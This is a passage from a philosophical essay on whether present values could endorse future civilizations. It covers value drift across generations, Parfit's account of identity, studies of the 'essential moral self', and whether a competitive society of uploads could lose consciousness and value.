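Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which takes people to the limits of present human abilities or slightly past them, but opposes radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond. Much of his case depends on "veridical engagement". John Danaher's blog post *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) defines this as being able to imagine more or less accurately doing something or being in some state. A modest chess player can follow Kasparov's notes on his own games,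 but nobody can imagine examining 200 million positions per second, as the computer Deep Blue did when it beat him. Agar thinks this is why matches between computers bore most people.

Agar allows that radically enhanced people might discover thrilling goods of their own, as children do when they grow up. But according to Brennan's *Weak transhumanism* (2023), Agar argues that we should decide whether to become like them using our current evaluative framework, in which their feats have little value for us. He also predicts that enhanced people would find their former lives boring and irrelevant, so the change would in effect kill off their past selves.

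Agar asks whether enhancement is prudent for the person who undergoes it, but someone could reasonably refuse the electric sense for herself and still be glad that her great-grandchildren had it. At worst, his claim about our lack of interest means that the art counts for nothing, and the festival still scores 0.95. Danaher doubts that the claim is about value and thinks it may only explain a quirk of human psychology. He can easily imagine a superhuman marathon, since he can imagine both sprinting and running for a long time.

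Agar's prediction about boredom is more serious. If people with the electric sense came to find their friends dull, the festival would turn into the hermitage without anyone having planned it. A reviewer of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews considers such predictions speculative psychology, and asks whether an eighteenth-century critic who foresaw modern computers could have condemned them for the same reasons. The reviewer also compares Agar's alarm with that of Romans who feared Christians and segregationists who feared integration. These examples are a good warning against trusting alarm, but they don't show that the predicted loss would be harmless if it happened. We know that many people with computers still enjoy mathematics, but nobody can yet check whether people with an electric sense would still enjoy their friends.

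### Can a path of understanding lead to a new value?

We could try to reach the electric art gradually. People might begin by wearing a device that turns electric fields into vibrations on the skin, and some would learn to recognize patterns. Their children might have a simple sense organ, and their grandchildren a better one. Each generation could explain its discoveries to its parents, who would have felt a cruder version. People often acquire values in this way. The encyclopedia's example is love. Neither coffee with a new acquaintance nor the dinner that follows changes anyone, but after some decades the two people have changed in ways neither could have imagined. Callard, whose dilemma about self-creation came up earlier, thinks such changes can be rational. Someone learning to appreciate wine has only a vague idea of what she is aiming at, but she can have provisional reasons to pursue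 it.

Brennan applies the same idea to whole societies. Each generation would make only moderate enhancements, which it can imagine fairly well because they lie only slightly beyond its own abilities. Eventually these would add up to what we would call a radical enhancement. Societies would take long pauses, hold a public debate before every step, and always have the option to stop.

The obvious objection is that small changes can add up to any change in values. Suppose that each generation cares 1% less about friendship than the one before and 1% more about the fields. Nobody would notice the difference between parents and children, but after 100 generations people would have 37% of our concern for friendship, and after 500 they would have less than 1%. Every generation might have approved of its own step. Brennan accepts that his process would eventually alienate enhanced people from their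 unenhanced ancestors, but he regards this as an acceptable consequence of progress, since humanity would have chosen each step as an improvement. But the 499th generation judged the last step by its own values, so its approval is no evidence that our generation would approve. Being able to stop would not prevent the change either, because the 499th generation would see nothing wrong.

The path therefore has to satisfy the people at each stage, and those at the end must also understand what they left behind and be able to give the people at the start reasons they could accept. These demands resemble the conditions that excluded most of Nora's routes to paperclips. The 500th generation would fail them, because it could tell us nothing about friendship except that it doesn't miss it. People who gave up slavery don't have this problem. They might not satisfy Mill's strict requirement, because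 they no longer enjoy being masters, but they know what masters wanted, and they can appeal to something a slave-owner already understands, such as the fear of losing one's children at an auction.

Some new goods may be impossible to explain to people at the start, and they would count for nothing under this standard even if they were wonderful. Present people can still endorse the festival for the friendship and joy it keeps, and accept its art as harmless and possibly good, so requiring a path of understanding for every addition would be too strict. The hermitage does need such a path, because the art is all it has. Its supporters would have to convince people who love their friends that the fields are worth several times as much. In cases between the two, supporters of a new value have more to explain when it displaces more of the old goods.

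## Must a civilization stay the same civilization while its values change?

A civilization that had gradually stopped caring about friendship would still descend from ours, and it might keep our records and live in our cities. Someone could argue that this continuity counts in its favour, because it is better for a civilization to change than to end. A man of 70 is very different from the boy he was at 10, but we don't say that the boy died. To assess this argument, we need to know what makes a civilization the same one over time and why remaining the same one would matter.

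### Connectedness and continuity

Philosophers have mostly asked this question about persons. Parfit's account in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) starts from direct psychological links, such as the link between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. Persisting beliefs, desires and character traits are also links. Two stages of a life are connected to the degree that such links hold between them. They are strongly connected if they have at least half as many links as hold from one day to the next in the lives of nearly every actual person. They are continuous if overlapping chains of strong connectedness join them.

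A woman of 70 may remember little of being 10 and share few of that girl's aims. But she has strong connections to herself yesterday, who had strong connections to herself the day before, and so on for sixty years. This chain makes her continuous with the girl, even though the two are not strongly connected. Identity has to be transitive, meaning that if A is the same person as B, and B the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Strong connectedness isn't transitive, so Parfit bases identity on continuity, with the extra condition that no other person is also continuous with the earlier one.

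Parfit thinks that once we know how strong all the links are, there is no further fact about whether someone has survived. Most people find this hard to believe about themselves but easy to believe about groups. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members form a club with the same name and rules. If the old club had no rule about reviving it, there is no answer to whether this is the same club, even for someone who knows everything that happened. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) says much the same about England and the Norman Conquest. It may be unclear whether a nation survived, but once we know how far its people and political system continued, there is nothing left to discover.

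### Links between generations

No one remembers their great-grandparents' experiences, but people inherit diaries, films and family stories. Uploads could perhaps also leave their children memories. Parfit imagines surgeons copying some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain, so that Jane seems to remember lightning striking a Venetian bell-tower, an event only Paul saw. Institutions also link generations, since a court may follow rulings by judges who died centuries ago. So do the values that parents and schools teach.

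A civilization's projects correspond to a person's intentions. Masons began Cologne Cathedral in 1248, and their successors stopped around 1560 with the building unfinished. Builders resumed work in 1842, relying partly on a medieval drawing of the west front, and finished in 1880. They carried out a plan that about ten generations had neglected. Generations centuries apart can therefore be linked directly, and written records make such links much easier.

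Values that pass only from parents to children are less secure. Suppose a civilization has 100 values, each with a 5% chance of being replaced by a new one each generation. Neighbouring generations then share about 95 values and would think each other quite normal. After n generations, the expected share of the original values that remain is 0.95^n. The right-hand column of the table also assumes that ten of the original 100 are core values.

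| Generations | Years, at 25 per generation | Original values left | Chance that all ten core values survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | 125 | 77% | 8% |
| 14 | 350 | 49% | 0.08% |
| 45 | 1,125 | 10% | almost 0 |

After 14 generations, less than half of the original values remain. If we apply Parfit's rule to generations, two of them are strongly connected when they share at least half as many values as neighbours normally do. Neighbours here share 95, so the threshold is 47.5, and the 15th generation is the first that is not strongly connected to the founders. All the generations are still continuous with one another, and will remain so as long as the pattern holds.

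The right-hand column is more worrying because even between parents and children, who share 95% of their values, there is a 40% chance that at least one core value has been lost. Counting links is therefore a very poor guide to whether the founders would endorse their descendants, since it gives the loss of a core value the same weight as the loss of a minor one, such as a taste in hats.

Real societies don't lose values at random, because they put more effort into teaching children not to kill than into teaching them which hats to wear. But even if each core value has only a 0.1% chance of disappearing per generation, the chance that all ten survive is 87% over 14 generations and 41% over 90 generations, or 2,250 years. To keep its core values for very long periods, a civilization would need some way to notice that it had lost one and restore it, such as going back to its old books and asking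 whether its ancestors were right.

### Murder-Gandhi

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander tells a story about accepting change in small steps. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million for each pill he takes, and each pill removes 1% of his original reluctance to murder. He would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer at once, but with 99% of his reluctance he would still be very peaceful, and the money could save lives. Suppose he is willing to take only five pills. After taking them, he has 95% of his original reluctance and would be comfortable with 90%. If he keeps accepting five more pills, after 20 rounds he will have earned $100 million and will have no reluctance left.

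The Gandhi of each round endorsed that round's change, but the original Gandhi endorsed only the first. Endorsement is not transitive here because small differences add up, which is also why strong connectedness is not transitive. Continuity requires only that each stage be strongly connected to the next, so it holds between the first Gandhi and the last. It would also hold between us and almost any descendants who changed slowly enough. So if we approved of every civilization continuous with ours, we would also approve of the equivalent of the last Gandhi.

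Small steps don't always have this effect. Someone who accepts the first line of a 500-step mathematical proof and checks each step should accept the last line, however surprising it is, because the same rules of inference apply throughout. Each pill, however, changes the rule that Gandhi uses to judge the next one. A civilization's history resembles the proof if each generation changes its values for reasons that the first generation would have recognized, and the pills if people simply mind something a little less than their parents did.

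Refusing the first pill would mean giving up an almost free $1 million, so Alexander instead suggests a "Schelling fence", named after the Schelling point. The fence is an arbitrary line that takes on special importance as a boundary. Gandhi could swear to stop at five pills. If he didn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth.

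### Binding later selves

Parfit describes a man who uses his wife in roughly this way. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard her husband as only "his corrupted later self".

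In middle age he has lost his ideals. He asks her to revoke the document and releases her from her promise. If she had promised never to give him cigarettes, she could ignore his pleading, because addiction clouds a person's judgement. But her husband is calm and in his right mind, and most of us think such a person can always release someone from a promise made to him. Parfit argues that she can refuse if she thinks that in some sense he is not the man she made the promise to. She may feel that the young man she loved no longer exists, and that she owes him loyalty as people owe loyalty to the dead.

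The wife's position is much like that of someone who judges our descendants on our behalf. She has seen things the young man hadn't, so she can do more than follow his instructions literally. Suppose her husband changed his mind because he learned that moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year. The young man wanted to help the peasants, so if he had known this, he would probably have wanted her to consent. But if her husband has simply come to enjoy being rich, she should refuse. He may be equally continuous with the young man in both cases, so the difference depends on what the young man would want if he were better informed, which is an idealization of his values. A harder case is a husband who has read widely and now thinks that property rights matter more than equality. An informed young socialist might or might not have come to agree, and his wife would have to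 decide how many of his possible idealized selves need to agree.

Whole societies also sometimes try to protect their present values from later change. The West German constitution of 1949 forbids amendments that would affect its protection of human dignity. Such a rule is only as good as the values it protects, and the American constitution of 1787 used one for a much worse purpose. It forbade any amendment before 1808 that would allow Congress to ban the import of slaves.

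In practice, it is also harder for a civilization than for an individual to find a guardian whose values won't change along with its own. The Russian's wife can keep her ideals while he loses his, and Gandhi's friend takes no pills, but later generations raise and appoint the judges who guard a constitution. If everyone's values drift together, the judges will read the old words in the new way and think they are being faithful to the founders.

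### Branches, closest continuers and stories

Descendants may also split into groups that lose contact, for example around different stars. Parfit imagines people who reproduce by dividing, like amoebae. Eve divides into Secunda and Tertia, who each divide in turn, and the fiftieth person in the tree is Quinquagesima. She is psychologically continuous with Eve and inherits general abilities such as speech, but she has none of the features that distinguished Eve from other people. Parfit calls Eve an "ancestral self" of Quinquagesima rather than one of her past selves.

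Suppose a person, Eve, divides into two people who are equally continuous with her. They are different people, so they can't both be Eve, and it would be arbitrary to choose one. Parfit concludes that Eve does not survive, but that her relation to each of them is about as good as ordinary survival. This is his main reason for thinking identity is not what matters. If our civilization sent out two equally faithful colonies and then left the Earth, neither colony would be the same civilization as ours, but this would hardly be a tragedy.

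Branches of a civilization drift from each other faster than either drifts from its origin. In the 95% model, two colonies that separate now will each have 49% of our values after 14 generations, but on average only 24% of our values will survive in both. Each colony might seem more alien to the other than it does to us.

Parfit also imagines people who fuse every autumn and divide every spring. In their world, everyone who lived before one date could be an ancestral self of everyone who lives after some later date. Human descent is a little like this, since children combine two family lines and siblings divide them again. If we count ancestry and teaching as continuity, nearly all distant descendants would be continuous with nearly all of us, whatever their values, so we couldn't use continuity to tell good descendants from bad ones.

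Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), picks out one successor. A later thing is the same as an earlier one if it grows out of the earlier one and resembles it closely enough, and more closely than any rival does. In his example, the Vienna Circle of philosophers has 20 members when the Nazis drive them out, and three of them go on meeting in Istanbul. In 1943 the three hear that all the others are dead and conclude that they are the Vienna Circle. In 1945 they learn that nine other members reached America and have been meeting there all along. The American group is therefore the closest continuer, and the three in Istanbul are only an offshoot.

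This seems a sensible way to use the name. But if we apply it to descendants, whether a colony counts as our civilization depends on events elsewhere. A colony could become our civilization because a plague killed a more faithful colony a hundred light years away. Nobody in the surviving colony would have become kinder or crueller, so an idealized judge would have no reason to rate its way of life differently, although she would mourn the dead.

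In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman defends a narrative theory, on which a person's identity depends on a life story that the person can partly explain and that fits the basic facts. A civilization might likewise remain itself as long as its members can tell a true story about how they came to be as they are. This view captures a kind of continuity that counting links misses. American abolitionists, for example, could present the end of slavery as fulfilling a promise in the Declaration of Independence, so a large change in practice looked like faithfulness to an old ideal.

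The last Gandhi can tell a good story too. He used to be squeamish, he was paid well to take a hundred pills, and now he is free of his inhibitions. Everything in the story is true. Requiring the story to be true usefully excludes civilizations that lie about their past, but a people that became cruel could still meet the requirement by giving an honest account of the change. To exclude them, we would have to ask whether the story gives the people at its beginning reasons they could accept, which is again a question about endorsement.

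### What people mean by "no longer the same"

Psychologists have tested which changes make ordinary people say that someone is no longer the same person. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) gave 148 Americans a story about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Each participant read one of five versions and rated their agreement with the statement that the recipient was still Jim, from 1 ("completely agree") to 7 ("completely disagree").

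| What Jim lost | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The ability to recognize objects by sight | 2.7 |
| Memories of his own life | 3.7 |
| His desires | 3.7 |
| His moral conscience | 4.8 |

The gap between the first two rows could have been due to chance. Only the loss of conscience moved the average past the neutral point of 4, and only slightly. In that version, 61% of participants said in their own words that morality is what gives a person their identity, while only 34% said this about memory in the amnesia version.

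In their next experiment, 209 Americans considered pills that would each permanently remove one of 62 traits. They rated how much the person would change, from 0% (the same person) to 100% (completely different). Moral traits averaged 61%, personality traits 52%, desires 40%, memories 39% and perception 38%. Knowing how to ride a bike and memories of commuting were rated lowest. The pattern seems fairly robust. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, records a successful 2025 replication by Feldman and Wong that also compared morality with ideology and religion.

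These results suggest that most people would not agree with Parfit's approach of counting psychological links, because they give a few moral traits more weight than a great many memories. The results also suggest that people may be willing to say that descendants who had lost our conscience were no longer us, even if those descendants had complete archives.

The direction of change also matters. Heiphetz et al. (2018) report earlier work by Kevin Tobia in which adults thought that fictional characters changed identity more when they became worse than when they became better. De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues, in *Normative judgments and individual essence*, found the same for things that are not persons. They described a nation, a university, a band, a conference or a scientific paper that either improved or deteriorated. In the nation's case, most regions of an imaginary country went from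 teaching people to express their opinions freely to teaching them to discriminate against those who were different, or the reverse. The 234 participants who passed a comprehension check agreed more strongly that the thing was no longer the same when it had become worse (5.67 out of 7) than when it had become better (4.99).

In a second experiment, with 244 participants, De Freitas and colleagues described organizations that became more liberal or more conservative. Conservatives were more likely to say that an organization had lost its identity when it became liberal, and liberals when it became conservative. The correlations were modest, at about 0.25 each, so most of the variation had other causes. In the first experiment, even improvements produced ratings well above the midpoint of 4, so big changes make people doubt that a nation is the same whether they are for better or worse.

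It is also unclear how literally the participants meant their answers. People say a friend has been "a different person" since her divorce without thinking that she is no longer the same individual. The participants may have been rating how much Jim or Bellshore had changed in ways they cared about.

If so, the experiments weaken the case for using identity as a test of descendants' values. When someone asks whether a future civilization is still ours, her answer probably already depends on whether she likes what it has become, even if she thinks she is settling a factual question before judging it. If she concludes that the civilization should not count as a success because it is no longer ours, she may only be repeating that she dislikes it.

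### Monstrous heirs and admirable strangers

We can separate identity from value by imagining two futures that each have one without the other. In the first, our lineage continues unbroken for ten thousand years, with the same libraries, parliaments and place names. Each generation thinks its parents were slightly too squeamish, until eventually people breed conscious servants and torture them for entertainment. In the second, a natural disaster kills everyone on Earth, and long afterwards an unrelated species from another star settles here. Its members are kind, curious and devoted to their friends, and they have never heard of us.

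On nearly any idealization of present values, the future with the torturers is worse than extinction, and the future with the aliens is much better than an empty planet. So being the same civilization is neither sufficient nor necessary for endorsement. One could object that the aliens would have flourished somewhere anyway, so their arrival doesn't make up for our loss. This is a good reason to prevent the disaster, but not a reason to prefer the torturers' future, since the universe would be better without them whether or not the aliens exist. Whether it is reasonable to prefer one's own species as such is a separate question.

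Continuity can still matter a little. Parfit denies that only continuity is important, because a person could stop loving everyone he now loves without any break in continuity, and he would greatly regret that. Parfit also denies that losing links is always bad. He imagines that hypnosis rids him of his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his nicotine addiction and all memories of a wretched life. He would have far fewer links to the man who woke up, but would welcome the change. So he suggests that the value to him of his relation to a later person depends on both how closely they are connected and how good he thinks that person's features are.

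Suppose we judge descendants in the same way, with 90% of the score for how good their civilization is and 10% for how closely it is connected to ours. The aliens would score 0.90 if they were otherwise ideal. Equally good descendants who drift as in the 95% model would score about 0.95 after 14 generations and 0.901 after 90, when they would have almost no advantage over the aliens. If the 10% depended on continuity instead, the descendants would keep the whole bonus forever, but so would the torturers. I see no way to measure closeness that gives distant descendants a lasting advantage and denies it to monstrous ones, unless the measure already depends on what they have become.

 

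People have more specific reasons to care about their own successors. Many want someone to finish what they started, go on speaking their language, or tend their graves. Strangers could do some of this, but only if they happened to want to. Successors can also inherit responsibilities. They could make amends for what we have done, which even a kind alien civilization could not. Parfit suggested in 1973 that it may make sense to believe we inherit our parents' commitments, though he noted that most of us do not think our children are bound by ours. In 1952 West Germany agreed to pay Israel compensation for Nazi crimes because it regarded itself as the successor of the state that committed them, even though it had rejected the values that led to those crimes.

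Special concern can also make a bad future worse. People are often more ashamed of a massacre by their own country than of one by a foreign country, and it is no comfort that future torturers will be descended from our great-grandchildren. Giving continuity a large positive weight also has strange results. If continuity made up half of the score, a lineage whose members led entirely worthless lives would score 0.5 merely by descending from us, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5.

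## Could any idealization endorse a civilization without consciousness?

The torturers and the kind aliens are conscious, so their lives can go well or badly for them. Our descendants might not be conscious. Bostrom describes how this could happen gradually in a society that keeps getting richer and more intelligent.

### How a society could empty itself

In Bostrom's story, people first upload and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate modules of an uploaded mind, such as its ability to do arithmetic, and connect them to modules of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and so earn more. If several standards survive, some modules can specialize in translating between them.

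Suppose an upload called Ines runs a small business in this economy. She used to do her own accounts, but now an arithmetic module does them faster and more cheaply. Then she hires a language module to turn her thoughts into letters and contracts. Eventually she hires an executive module, which scans her goals and manages her property to achieve them. Each purchase is sensible, and none requires her to care less about anything. Her neighbour prefers to do his own thinking. Bostrom compares people like him to hobbyists who knit their own cardigans, and expects more efficient competitors to displace them over time.

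Even a small difference in efficiency can let the outsourcers displace the hobbyists if it lasts. Suppose that hobbyists start with 99% of the wealth, and that the outsourcers' wealth grows 1% a year faster than theirs. The outsourcers will own half the wealth after about 460 years, and the hobbyists will own less than 0.5% after 1,000 years. Since uploads can copy themselves quickly, the change could take much less time.

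Extreme specialization might be inefficient. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module that fits it, and both might need a matching executive module, so the most efficient bundle could be about the size of a human mind. Economists use a similar argument to explain why companies hire employees instead of contracting out all their work. Bostrom accepts that such bundles might be the most efficient but sees no compelling reason to be confident that they are. Human-type minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy skills at will or exchange large amounts of data with other brains.

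If specialization wins, the final society will contain structures far more intricate than anything today, but nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom calls this an uninhabited society, and in his later book *Superintelligence* (2014) he compares it to a Disneyland without children. He points out that we already value some complex things only for their usefulness. We close companies that no longer help anyone, we delete computer code, and a surgeon may remove the part of a brain that causes epilepsy. He thinks most of us would value an alien structure as complex as a brain only if we thought it could have experiences. He also thinks a conscious mind on a silicon chip would matter as much as one made of neurons.

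It is hard to say when Ines disappears. People who use calculators are still conscious, so the arithmetic module probably does her no harm. But once other modules make her decisions, remember her past and notice what is important to her, there may be nobody left to have her experiences. Her property might still be used to pursue her goals, as a foundation can keep spending its founder's money long after the founder has died.

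### Would selection remove consciousness?

Bostrom describes this scenario to undermine confidence that evolution will go on producing things we value, not to predict that it will happen. The scenario depends on two assumptions, that the modules are not conscious and that conscious minds can't compete with them.

In a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith compares consciousness to holidays. A ruthless employer gives workers only as much holiday as keeps them productive, and would prefer workers who needed none. Similarly, if consciousness uses resources that a mind could use to compete, selection will favour minds without it. This resembles the extremal Goodhart argument, with power as the measure that everyone maximizes.

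Carlsmith also takes seriously the opposite view, that any intelligent agent able to reflect on itself is conscious. Competitors who want to spread through space have to build spaceships and outwit their rivals, so they will probably need detailed models of the world and of themselves. If consciousness comes with such models, selection for intelligence will preserve it even if nobody values it. Carlsmith thinks the question is open.

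The disagreement is largely about what a civilization gives up by keeping consciousness. Abolishing holidays frees time for work because people can't work and be on holiday at once. But if the experience of noticing a mistake is the same thing as the process that corrects it, an engineer could not remove the experience without also removing the correction.

*Consciousness and Competition*, a ForeCast podcast interview with Carlsmith, includes an argument that consciousness does something useful. People talk about their experiences, and this talk is evidence of experience only if experience helps cause it. So consciousness affects behaviour, and evolution may have kept it because it helped solve some problem, and artificial minds will face many of the same problems.

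But even if consciousness is useful, other minds might manage without it, as bats fly without feathers. Consciousness might also be a spandrel, a by-product of evolution that does nothing useful itself. Carlsmith imagines someone who doesn't understand flight building a machine that looks like a bird and flaps its wings, but probably won't fly. Engineers who copy the features that accompany consciousness in humans, without understanding what consciousness is, may likewise fail to produce it, and in Bostrom's economy nobody is trying to.

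Everyday skills give some support to both sides. A learner driver has to think about every gear change, while an experienced driver changes gear without noticing. This suggests that routine work can do without consciousness, or at least without attention. But if a child runs into the road, the experienced driver is aware of nothing else. A competitive economy would be full of surprises, so selection might remove consciousness from most of its parts and leave it in those that deal with the unexpected. A civilization with one conscious planner for every billion unconscious modules would still contain conscious beings, though its value might depend entirely on how the planners' lives went.

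How the modules share information could matter too. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when the brain makes its content available to many specialized processes at once. An upload whose memory, speech and planning belong to separate companies may no longer share information this widely. Perhaps the market as a whole would do so instead, but few people think today's markets are conscious.

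All these arguments assume that uploads are conscious. Carlsmith defends the possibility by imagining that you open your head and find a computer made of gold. Someone then runs the same program on a computer made of silver. It behaves exactly as you do, and nothing in the program depends on the metal, so it would be strange if only the gold computer were conscious. He grants that real brains are harder to compare with computers, because neurons run on a molecule called ATP, and perhaps nobody could replace it without redesigning everything else. Some people also object that simulating a brain need not produce consciousness, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet. Carlsmith doesn't think these difficulties show that consciousness needs biology. But if it does, nobody in Bostrom's society is conscious once everyone has uploaded, even if the uploads still write love letters and do their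 own sums.

We could try to find out whether descendants are conscious by listening to what they say. Carlsmith imagines aliens with very different bodies who have never heard of consciousness but have a word, "Blargle", and are puzzled by Blargle in just the ways we are puzzled by consciousness. He would conclude that they are conscious. The test works less well for uploads and machines that have learned from human writing, because they could repeat our puzzles without having discovered them on their own.

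Descendants might also know that consciousness is valuable and still lose it. In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith imagines a branch of mathematics in which false beliefs made people more powerful. Selection for intelligence would usually favour true beliefs, but strong enough selection for power could produce excellent mathematicians who held false beliefs in that branch. Similarly, minds that understood the value of experience but were slightly less willing to sacrifice for it could displace the others.

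### Is experience necessary for value?

The usual view is that if selection removed consciousness completely, nothing of value in itself would remain, except perhaps things like beauty. Pain is bad and pleasure is good, and only conscious beings can feel either. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) calls this one of the less controversial claims in ethics, and reports that some people think all and only beings with this capacity have moral standing. Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, explains the appeal of this view before attacking it. The brain of a patient under anaesthetic may enter states very like pain. If we were sure that the patient felt nothing, we might find these states interesting, but we wouldn't worry much about them.

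Charles Siewert's book *The Significance of Consciousness* (1998) asks what we would give up to keep our own experience. Suppose your body could go on working, talking and succeeding just as it would have done, but you would never experience anything again. Many people would consider this little better than death. Ines's executive module offers her something similar. The thought experiment is good evidence that people value experience highly in their own lives, but weaker evidence about beings who never had any experience to lose.

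In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the British philosopher G. E. Moore argued that a world could be good with nobody in it. He imagined two worlds that no one ever sees, one with mountains, rivers and sunsets in perfect proportion and the other a heap of filth, and concluded that it is better for the beautiful world to exist. But later in the book he called the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with that of being conscious of beauty. In *Ethics* (1912) he went further and said that nothing seems to be intrinsically good unless it contains some feeling and some other form of consciousness. So even Moore, the best-known defender of uninhabited worlds, offers little support for Bostrom's society.

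Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, tests the usual view with philosophical zombies, which are beings as much like humans as possible but without consciousness. If a runaway trolley will kill either one conscious human or one zombie, Chalmers is sure that we should save the human. He is fairly sure of this even if there are five zombies. He is much less sure about a choice between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. If zombies don't matter at all, we should save the chicken. But in practice Chalmers would kill the chicken, partly because he thinks he might be wrong about zombies.

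Chalmers rejects a narrower view, on which only beings who can feel pleasure or suffering matter. He imagines "Vulcans", who consciously see and think but never feel pleasure, pain, joy or sadness. They can still judge that science or their families are important, and act on that judgement. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and that killing one is roughly as bad as killing a human. He also argues that if a complete lack of feeling made a life worthless, either people with very faint feelings would matter much less than the rest of us, or the tiny step from faint feelings to none would make an enormous difference.

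A society of Vulcans would therefore contain conscious beings, though idealizations would disagree about how good it was. It would have no value if only pleasure matters, but it might have a lot if discovery by conscious minds matters. Chalmers wouldn't choose to become a Vulcan, since he thinks their experience is greatly impoverished. The philosopher Declan Smithies imagines a much simpler being, a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. Chalmers is somewhat inclined to say that the blob matters a little, but he isn't sure. A galaxy of such blobs would contain plenty of consciousness, but hardly anybody would be satisfied with it.

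### Can unconscious beings have welfare?

Some philosophers think a life can go well without any experience. Many people accept that one life can go better than another that feels exactly the same, for example because one person's friends are loyal and the other's secretly despise him. This is one reason to believe that welfare consists in getting what you want, or in having certain goods such as knowledge and friendship. Neither obviously requires consciousness, since an unconscious mind might have aims and achieve them.

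Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this reasoning to artificial agents. They argue that some AI systems may already have beliefs and desires, and so may have welfare even if they are not conscious. Levy's *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about animals. Levy denies that moral standing requires consciousness, and thinks that mental states which may not be conscious can provide much of its basis.

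In a possible reply, Chalmers agrees that knowledge, friendship and satisfied desires have value beyond the experiences that go with them, but suggests that they have this value only for conscious beings, because nothing can mean anything to a being that isn't conscious. He calls this explanation speculative. On this view, consciousness is like the multiplier c in the mixed formula for a future's value, since the other goods count only when consciousness is present.

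The reply has an awkward consequence if any consciousness at all is enough. Suppose engineers gave each agent in an unconscious society a faint, constant experience of brightness and changed nothing else. All the society's friendships and discoveries would then acquire value, although nobody would be aware of them. It seems more plausible that the experience has to be connected to the goods, as when a scientist understands her discovery or a friend enjoys a visit. This stricter requirement might exclude some things in our own lives that we value without being aware of them, such as the loyalty of a friend who defends us behind our backs.

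The theories of unconscious welfare give little support to valuing Bostrom's original society. An arithmetic module has no more desires than a pocket calculator, and an executive module pursues Ines's goals rather than its own, so a desire theorist could call that society uninhabited too. The theories give more support to valuing a society of whole agents who are not conscious but have their own aims, remember their pasts and cooperate with one another. Selection might produce either society, and the two could deserve very different scores.

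### What if consciousness is an illusion?

Illusionists think we are wrong about what consciousness is. Strong illusionists hold that subjective experience only seems to exist. Weak illusionists hold that it exists but lacks some of the properties it appears to have, such as being more than a physical process. Kammerer argues that anyone who thinks the mind is entirely physical has to accept one of these views.

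If strong illusionism is true, humanity is already a civilization without phenomenal consciousness, yet it would be strange to infer that our values give us reason to reject the present world. Someone who became a strong illusionist would still want an anaesthetic before surgery and still prefer a living grandchild to a lifelike replica. To decide whether she could endorse a future civilization, she would have to ask which physical processes she had been calling experience, and whether her descendants would have them.

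Kammerer argues that such processes can't mark a sharp moral boundary, partly because the boundary is indeterminate. Suppose human consciousness turns out to be a certain way of broadcasting information within the brain. Another creature may broadcast information in a partly similar way, and there may be no fact about whether it is similar enough. We would have to decide whether to call the creature conscious, and Kammerer thinks that moral standing shouldn't depend on such a decision. There may likewise be no moment at which Ines disappears, even for someone who knows everything about her modules.

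This is a serious problem for anyone who has to sort all creatures into those that matter and those that don't. It is less serious for someone scoring a future, because scores can have intermediate values. A judge could give some weight to Ines when half of her mind belongs to other companies, and less as they take over more of it. Nobody can name the exact point at which the weight should reach zero, but an arithmetic module working alone seems to be a clear case of something that should get none.

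Kammerer's other argument is about our evidence that experience matters, which is that pain seems obviously bad when we attend to our own. If introspection misleads us about what pain is, it may also mislead us about its value, and our conviction is then no more secure than other moral beliefs. Kammerer notes that most ancient Greeks seem to have seen nothing intrinsically bad in slavery. Dung's *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* defends the importance of conscious experience against both arguments. Kammerer (2024) maintains in *Sentientism still under threat* that they still threaten it.

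The argument from introspection is a bigger problem for a moral realist than for a subjectivist. The realist treats the apparent badness of pain as evidence of a fact about value, and that evidence may be faulty. A subjectivist asks only whether people would still care about pain after learning what it is, and almost everyone would. But someone who discovered that pain was one kind of information processing might also begin to care slightly about similar processing in unconscious machines. Theories based on desires instead of feelings have these problems too, because it can be just as unclear whether a simple creature has desires, and our own desires may seem important partly because we feel them.

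In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith considers a view close to illusionism, on which asking whether a machine is conscious is like asking whether a self-copying pattern on a computer is alive. Once we know what the pattern does, we only have to decide how to use the word. He finds this hard to believe about himself, because it seems to leave out the person looking through his eyes. But he also notes that a question about words can matter a great deal to someone whose aims depend on the answer. If a tree falls where nobody can hear it, we can usually just say that it causes vibrations but no experience of hearing. Someone whose only aim was to maximize sound would have to decide whether she wanted vibrations or experiences of hearing.

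Idealized people who care about consciousness could face the same choice when they judge a galaxy of unfamiliar minds. More information wouldn't help them, because they would already have all of it. Two people with the same facts and similar starting values might extend their concern differently, and both could be reasonable.

### Could a large unconscious society be better than a small conscious one?

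A society without consciousness could still contain things that some idealizations value for their own sake. Beauty is one candidate, but a fairly weak one. If unseen beauty has value, the universe would keep some value after our extinction, since it is full of stars that nobody sees, and an economy that surrounded every star with factories might reduce that value. Carlsmith, discussing whether a ruthlessly competitive world would be beautiful, finds factories only okay and missiles not very beautiful.

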